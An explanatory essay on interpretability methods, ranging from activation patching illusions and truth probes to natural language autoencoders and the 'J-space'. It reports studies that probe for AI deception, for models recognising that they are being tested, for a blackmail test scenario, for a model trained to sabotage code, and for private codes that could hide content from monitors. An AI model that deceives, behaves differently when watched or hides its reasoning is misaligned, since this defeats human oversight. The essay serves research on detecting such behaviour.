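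Examining what neurons output is one way to get better evidence about what they represent. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

### A patch that works through an unused route

Researchers can patch a direction instead of a set of neurons. They set the activation's component along that direction to its value on another input and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can have the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. They call this an interpretability illusion.

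Their smallest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. It has three hidden neurons, with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x for the input x, and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1, which gives hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and patches in values from a run on the input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5).

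| What the researcher patches | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch has to raise the sum of the first two neurons from 1, its value in the base run, to 5, its value in the source run. It adds 2 to each neuron because the direction weights them equally. This turns on the second neuron, which contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. The patch works as well as patching the third neuron, although the first two neurons contribute nothing in an ordinary run.

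Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. In this task, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this signal, both in the residual stream and in an MLP block between the two sets of heads. Earlier work had found no significant role for that block. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name.

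| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all of the MLP block's activations slightly helped the model to give the right answer, but replacing them along a single direction removed nearly half of its preference for that answer. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output. An MLP block's activations have many dimensions that can't affect its output. This block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so it has at least 2,304 such dimensions.

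The illusion may also explain why some edits to a model's facts work, such as making it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, so an edit can work through a dormant pathway in weights that never stored the fact. Other researchers had already noticed that edits to such weights succeed.

### Are these really illusions?

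In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with moving the field forward.

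The small network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction passes the input on, while two other directions become the disconnected and dormant ones. The network's behaviour doesn't favour either set of coordinates over the other. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of the residual stream, which are different parts of the network.

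Another possible defence of the direction in the MLP block is that it carries the signal, but a second direction normally cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically equivalent to their description, but find it implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts would have to contain such a cancelling pair. Either way, the block as a whole doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Researchers can check this by patching the whole block, without first agreeing on what counts as an illusion.

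### Almost any algorithm in any network

So far the researchers changed neurons or directions. The definition of causal abstraction also allows them to swap a variable in much more complicated coordinates. The map that translates activations into those coordinates, called an alignment map, only has to be reversible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

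- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

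The ferry model shows roughly why this is possible. Suppose the model uses wave height, but a researcher wants to show that it has a variable for "mentions a storm". Each message has its own activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the message from them. The researcher takes a message about fine weather and replaces its storm variable with the one from a message that mentions a storm. No real message produces this combination of coordinates, so the map can translate it into any activations that make the model reply "cancelled". The swap counts as a success because the algorithm gives the same reply. The same method would work for an absurd intermediate variable, as long as the algorithm's final replies were right.

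Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find one from limited data. They therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as maps on real networks.

One set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task of choosing between two names. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which represented whether the sentence later repeats the first or the second name. With the most powerful maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. Models with random weights can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can. A random network still passes on information about the names, and the map can learn the rest of the computation.

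In practice, not every alignment succeeded. In a simpler task, the network is given two pairs of inputs and must decide whether they are the same kind of pair, with both equal or both unequal. Alignments between untrained networks and one algorithm reached more than 80% accuracy on this task. Alignments with another algorithm stayed at about 50%, even for trained networks, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. On the task with names, a map did badly when tested on names it hadn't been trained on. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, but testing on new sentences with the same names is not enough, because the maps for random networks passed that test.

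### What a linear map presupposes

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. This helps because a rotation can define new directions but can't perform operations such as multiplying two variables. In the Othello network, for example, no linear map could compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If swapping a direction has the predicted effects across many inputs, more of the computation must happen in the network.

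The results for the largest Pythia model fit this reasoning. The model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. The most complicated map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

But restricting the map to be linear assumes that the network stores the variable along directions, which is often what researchers want to find out. If the network stores the variable in another way, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they can't formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also learn some of the task. The illusion in GPT-2 small involved a single direction, so linearity doesn't prevent it either.

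Trying linear maps first is partly justified by what the rest of the network can use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) distinguishes accounts of representation that require only that information be present, accounts that require it to be in a usable format, and accounts that require the system to use it. A network with random weights can carry information about two names without having it in a format that its later layers can use. A complicated map can convert that information into a usable format that the network lacks. In a transformer, later parts begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can easily use information along a direction. Because they can then process it nonlinearly, this doesn't prove that the network uses only linear formats.

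### Harding's three conditions

None of these tests is enough by itself, and philosophers have tried to define a combined standard. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input. The first two resemble the information and use principles that Chalmers found in most theories of content.

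- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. A researcher can test this by training a probe and checking that it works on new inputs.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task. Removing the information, while leaving other information unchanged, should make the output worse in the expected way.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could get the property wrong. Correcting them for an input on which they are wrong should improve the output.

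A researcher who changes a component needs to check that the model's output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output has changed, but it still represents the subject as singular.

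To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. The model may be treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, then check whether the model becomes more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

This third condition lets researchers explain a network's failures as well as its successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost follows an algorithm for judging whether inputs are the same. If it gives the wrong answer for two different inputs, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them as the same. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the condition out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Even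 so, a label is easier to test if it predicts which mistakes a researcher can correct.

Harding presents the tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate. Nobody can check that an intervention left every other property unchanged, so researchers must choose which properties to check. They also have to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for the way the rest of the network reads the activations. Harding suggests linear probes, which again rely on the assumption behind linear maps.

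The capitals neurons probably don't represent which city is the right answer. Their activations are nearly constant, so they seem to carry little information about the city, although Yavuz didn't train a probe and small differences can be informative. They clearly fail the second condition on the questions tested, because swapping in values from other questions replaces whatever the neurons held about the current one but barely changes the margin. Zeroing them did make the output worse, but it also removed the steady signal, so it didn't test whether they carry information about the city. To test the third condition, a researcher would have to find a question that the model gets wrong and correct the neurons' values. This is unlikely to help, given how little swapping them changed the margin.

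### Testing the Lion King group

For Goodfire's 18 neurons, researchers could start by writing down what each possible label predicts. The table assumes that no other neurons compensate.

| What the group stands for | Remove it in a riddle about another film | Remove it in a one-step question about *The Lion King* | Swap in values from a riddle about another film |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film *The Lion King* | Little effect | Worse answers | Answer changes |
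| The fact that Scar killed Simba's father | Little effect | Little effect, unless the question is about the killing | Answer changes |
| The second step of any such riddle | Worse answers | Little effect | Little effect |
| A steady signal needed for every answer | Worse answers | Worse answers | Little effect |

In the smaller models, Yavuz's groups had weak effects on other questions and were sensitive to values taken from those questions. This is evidence against the last two labels for those groups, but telling the first two apart would require one-step questions about the same film.

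Researchers could also use the models' mistakes as a test. When the smaller models fail on a two-step question, they typically give the intermediate name, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Researchers could select neurons using questions that the model answers correctly, then run the Hamlet question and patch in those neurons' values from "What is the capital of Denmark?" If the model then answered "Copenhagen", and patching in values from questions about other countries' capitals produced those capitals instead, the neurons would very likely carry information about the particular answer. The evidence would be even stronger if the patched values stayed within the neurons' normal range and patching the whole layer had a similar effect.

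Intervention would remove most of the ambiguity that matters in practice if labels that passed such tests kept predicting the effects of new interventions, on inputs where rival labels predict different effects. If incompatible labels kept passing, researchers would need further assumptions about how networks store information, and evidence for those assumptions that doesn't come from the same mappings between components and concepts.

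## Do readings of a model's thoughts have one right answer?

Even if some neurons passed every test for the concept "Scar", that would not settle whether the model believes that Scar killed Simba's father or is only repeating a story. Philosophers have disagreed since at least 1960 about whether questions about beliefs, even people's beliefs, have a single right answer.

### The translator and the rabbit

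In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because anyone who sees a rabbit also sees parts attached to it.

The linguist could point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. A yes seems to favour "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the question contains the local word for "same", which the linguist also had to translate. If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", a yes also fits "undetached rabbit part". The linguist can keep either translation of "gavagai" by changing how other words are translated. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a view known as the indeterminacy of translation.

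Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs, because what people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe. Suppose a passenger says "The ferry is off". Either "off" means "cancelled" and the passenger believes the ferry is cancelled, or it means "on its way" and the passenger believes it has left. Davidson proposed choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker most rational. If the passenger wants to catch the ferry and keeps waiting for it, the waiting makes little sense under either belief, so the interpreter must look for another meaning. But several interpretations may make a speaker equally rational.

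David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the speaker, whom he called Karl, including facts about Karl's brain. Chalmers notes that Lewis also proposed a format for the results, in which each entry gives an attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence in our language or Karl's that expresses the content. Lewis was more optimistic than Quine. If two different solutions perfectly fitted all the known constraints, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing.

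### The model or its interpreter

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the problem to Chalmers's thought log, a proposed running record of a model's attitudes. On one theory, a model's beliefs are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If incompatible sets of beliefs do this equally well, there is no unique sequence of beliefs to record, and the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either reject this theory or find stricter constraints on interpretation.

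Internal evidence constrains the possible readings somewhat. It helps separate beliefs from desires, and it makes some of Quine's adjustments look arbitrary. For example, if a model uses one circuit for "same" on every topic, it would be odd to translate the word differently only when the topic is rabbits.

But an interpreter could make the adjustment everywhere, changing "ferry" to "undetached ferry part" and every other word to match. Each internal state would keep its causes and effects, so no experiment on the network could favour one scheme over the other. An interpreter has the same kind of freedom with the rotated residual stream.

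This freedom is mostly harmless because the two schemes predict the same replies. An auditor needs to worry about interpretations that fit the evidence so far but predict different behaviour, such as "the model believes it is being tested" and "the model has noticed an unusual format". More evidence can help the auditor choose between them.

### Ambiguity as entropy

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure ambiguity, motivated by the idea that a conscious brain state can't have two different contents. If R is a representation and I its possible interpretations, then

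ambiguity = H(I | R)

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the interpretation that remains once the representation is known. It is zero when only one interpretation is possible and about 3.3 bits when ten are equally likely.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then shuffled their ten output neurons and tried to work out which neuron stood for which digit from the connections alone, by comparing the neurons' incoming weights. Suppose that in networks with known labels, the neurons for 3 and 8 have a similarity of 0.6, those for 1 and 8 have 0.3, and those for 1 and 3 have 0.1. In a new network, neurons P and R have a similarity of 0.6, P and Q have 0.3, and Q and R have 0.1. The best match is P = 8, Q = 1 and R = 3. With only two neurons, there would be only one similarity, so the comparison couldn't show which neuron was which.

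For the real networks, Lässig averaged the similarities from five labelled networks, then compared a new network's similarities with that average in all 3,628,800 possible orders. A second method used a decoder trained on 800 networks.

| Training of the networks | Digits identified by matching | Digits identified by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Without dropout | 38% | 25% |
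| None | 12% | 10% |

Guessing would give 10%. The networks recognised digits about equally well with and without dropout, so a network's accuracy doesn't show how ambiguous its connections are. The two methods gave different results for the same networks, so the measured ambiguity also depends on how well the researcher decodes them. Dropout didn't help throughout the network, since the decoder was better at identifying the position of input neurons in networks trained without it.

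A score of 100% doesn't show that the connections alone fix the meaning, because the matching method needs labelled networks and the researcher already knows that the task is to recognise ten digits. If someone relabelled the reference neuron for 8 as "a shape with two loops", the method would transfer that label just as accurately. The experiment therefore shows that networks with the same training can share a structure that lets researchers translate between them. It covers only small networks and a simple task, and it doesn't test beliefs.

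### Probes for truth

To find out what a model believes, researchers could train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, but outside small artificial worlds they often lack the labels to train it. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

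1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".
2. Save the activations for both. Subtract the average "yes" activation from the "yes" group and the average "no" activation from the "no" group, so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", by minimising the average of

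loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

Suppose the question is whether the morning ferry is cancelled. It is running, but the passenger who asks thinks it is cancelled.

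| What the probe detects | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The passenger's opinion | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the passenger's opinion. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) generalised this to any yes-or-no property of the questions. A probe would have zero loss if it output 1 and 0 for a question's two answers when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

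A linear probe can't detect every property, so the paper also reports experiments. When each prompt ended with either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned to detect that opinion.

Much like Davidson's constraint of rationality, the loss requires a coherent set of beliefs, but Alice's beliefs are coherent too. Her opinion is easy to separate from the truth using questions she gets wrong, whereas "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are hard to tell apart. It is harder to separate what the model believes from what it expects people to believe, because researchers' labels reflect what people believe.

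Researchers have since mostly gone back to training probes on labelled examples, for the narrower task of detecting deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, but they still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a wider range of lies and found that they systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that can't be identified from the transcript alone.

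A more recent approach gets the labels from experiments on the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran them without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether it had. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model believed, but the method only works for questions that such a rerun can answer. No probe has yet been shown to detect belief in general.

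### Turning activations into text

Researchers use probes to answer questions they have already thought of. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English without needing a question. The method then rebuilds the activation from that description, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a list of feature strengths.

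1. Take an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give it to the verbalizer, a copy of the target model. The activation takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer generates four or five short pieces of text about it.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, another copy that stops at the same layer. It outputs an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
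4. Adjust both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

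Plain copies of the target model produced nonsense at the start, so the researchers first trained both copies on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of each. This training alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable English.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check directly whether a description matches the model's thoughts, so the company counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

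### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, to "mouse" and "house" about equally often. Some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme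 in Opus 4.6.

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the situation. They add that the behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to replicate through the company's public interface.

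Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the altered state affects the choice, but object that it need not be a belief. It could also represent the task's instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would have the same effect in each case. This objection seems right. To show that the state is a belief, researchers would have to find that it also affects other decisions where the reward matters, such as when the model explains the formula to someone.

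### False details

Many claims in the descriptions are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for public models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

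Yet the descriptions are informative. A language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The general subject is often right even when the details are wrong. For Opus 4.6, claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and claims about specific details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

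They expected training to reduce false claims, because removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three public models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that long training can also make descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks. They reduced false claims by extending the method, for example by using activations from several layers and positions.

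People use the method mainly for its claims about the model's thinking, but they can't check those claims by reading the text, as they can with claims about the text itself.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

One such claim is that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent record of whether Opus 4.6 believed this, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing this belief if at least one description mentioned a test.

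- *Tests and real use.* Awareness appeared in 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work but in more than 5% on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its output.
- *Steering.* Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations increased awareness in the descriptions, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
- *Realistic wording.* Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests lowered awareness or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

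They conclude that the descriptions track the model's belief but don't measure its strength. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The steering result doesn't rule this out, because the direction came from comparing prompts and could include those features. The researchers did include real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, which can look like safety tests, but this addresses only one possible confusion. The checks are good evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that this state is a belief about being tested.

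### Does good reconstruction fix the meaning?

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. In their example, a state is described both as active on words like "sorry" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. If so, a false claim about the model's purpose would not lower the description's score.

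Zhang and Turner (2026) provide experimental support in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one autoencoder for the small language model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
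| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Starting from false descriptions hardly affected reconstruction, but it greatly changed what the descriptions claimed. Training removed some irrelevant material. When Claude ended every description with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But false claims that fit the text's theme can still help the reconstructor. The false descriptions also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction accuracy. An autoencoder that started from only the part about the final token still explained 67% of the variance.

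Denamganaï proved a more general result. Suppose the ferry model's verbalizer swapped "cancelled" and "running" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If z is the original description and σ is the swap, then

reconstructor(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = reconstructor(z)

Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the text would believe the opposite about the ferry. So even a perfect score can't guarantee that the words mean what people take them to mean. This resembles Quine's problem, except that here an observer can discover the swap by comparing the descriptions with the ferry timetable.

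Current autoencoders show little sign of using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. When Denamganaï gave the descriptions for Qwen to a reconstructor from a different model family, it did no worse than the reconstructor trained with them. Denamganaï found some evidence of a private code for Gemma, the other model in the study, but not enough to explain the poor results on both models.

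Those results came from a test in which a judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from nine. In the harder version, the eight wrong accounts differed from the true one by only a claim or two, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". A score of 0% matches a baseline that uses descriptions of other conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model that read the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored 92–100% when it read the conversations themselves. In the easier version, where the wrong accounts came from different conversations, judges scored 58–74% for Qwen.

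This is likely because the loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation and doesn't measure whether the description rules out a close alternative. The descriptions also never mentioned the hints in the multiple-choice experiment, although a linear probe could detect the hints' effect in the same activations.

Lek and colleagues also point out that a description can be informative without improving the best possible reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the two remaining directions still average to zero, so the error doesn't improve. They changed the training to reward descriptions for narrowing the range of possible activations. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, but it still didn't require claims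 to be true.

### Words the model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic announced another way to read a model's unspoken thoughts, which Axios covered in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). The underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the "J-space", a small part of the residual stream. Dawlah and colleagues later tested the J-space for information about who does what to whom.

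The method doesn't use a second model to write descriptions. For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J, which turns an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × norm(J h)

W is the matrix the model uses to score the next token, and "norm" is a rescaling step. A high score means the activation tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top token in several layers.

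The J-space contains the activations that are sums of a few of these token directions, typically no more than 25. It accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a concept, but for most of that representation's effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the J-space part of one concept with that of another put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the rest was replaced instead.

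This fixes content by use, so "orange" is the right reading if the activation disposes the model to produce that word. Such a reading is harder to make up than a verbalizer's description, and researchers can test it by intervention. In Lewis's format, it is close to an entry written in Karl's own language. We still have to assume that the model's words mean what ours do, which is reasonable for "orange" but less obvious for "believe" or "want".

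The same activation can also be decomposed in many ways, so the researchers have to require sparsity to choose among them, as with sparse autoencoders. They describe their limit on the number of tokens as somewhat arbitrary.

A single word is also weak evidence of the model's attitude. When a model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when it wasn't mentioned, but less often than when the model was told to think about it. According to Axios, "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in a model that had been trained to sabotage code. An auditor who didn't know about that training couldn't tell from these words whether the model intended fraud or suspected it.

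A word's absence from the J-space can also mislead. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared there. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The J-space therefore helps identify which concepts a model can report, but it doesn't provide a single correct reading of the model's beliefs.

### Separating rival readings

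To test the claim that a model believes it is being evaluated, researchers could choose prompts on which the rival readings make different predictions. The table lists the prompts on which each proposed state should be active.

| Prompt | Belief that this is a test | Artificial wording | Exam format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural request, after the developer has announced a test | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
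| A real customer's order, sent through a stilted template | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A real student's homework question | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If the state followed the first column, researchers could edit it and check whether the model's behaviour changed as a belief about being tested predicts, including in tasks they hadn't used to find the state. They should also train several verbalizers from different starting descriptions. If all of them produced the same claim, and judges could use their descriptions to reject close alternatives, the claim would be much more likely to come from the activation than from the verbalizer's training. Zhang and Turner's results suggest that current verbalizers would fail this test.

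If readings converged as researchers added such constraints, that would support Lewis's view that apparent ties indicate missing evidence. If some readings still differed but predicted the same behaviour under every possible intervention, Quine would be right about those, and an auditor could safely use any of them. A tie is dangerous when the readings predict different behaviour in situations nobody has tested, because an auditor might mistake it for a harmless tie.
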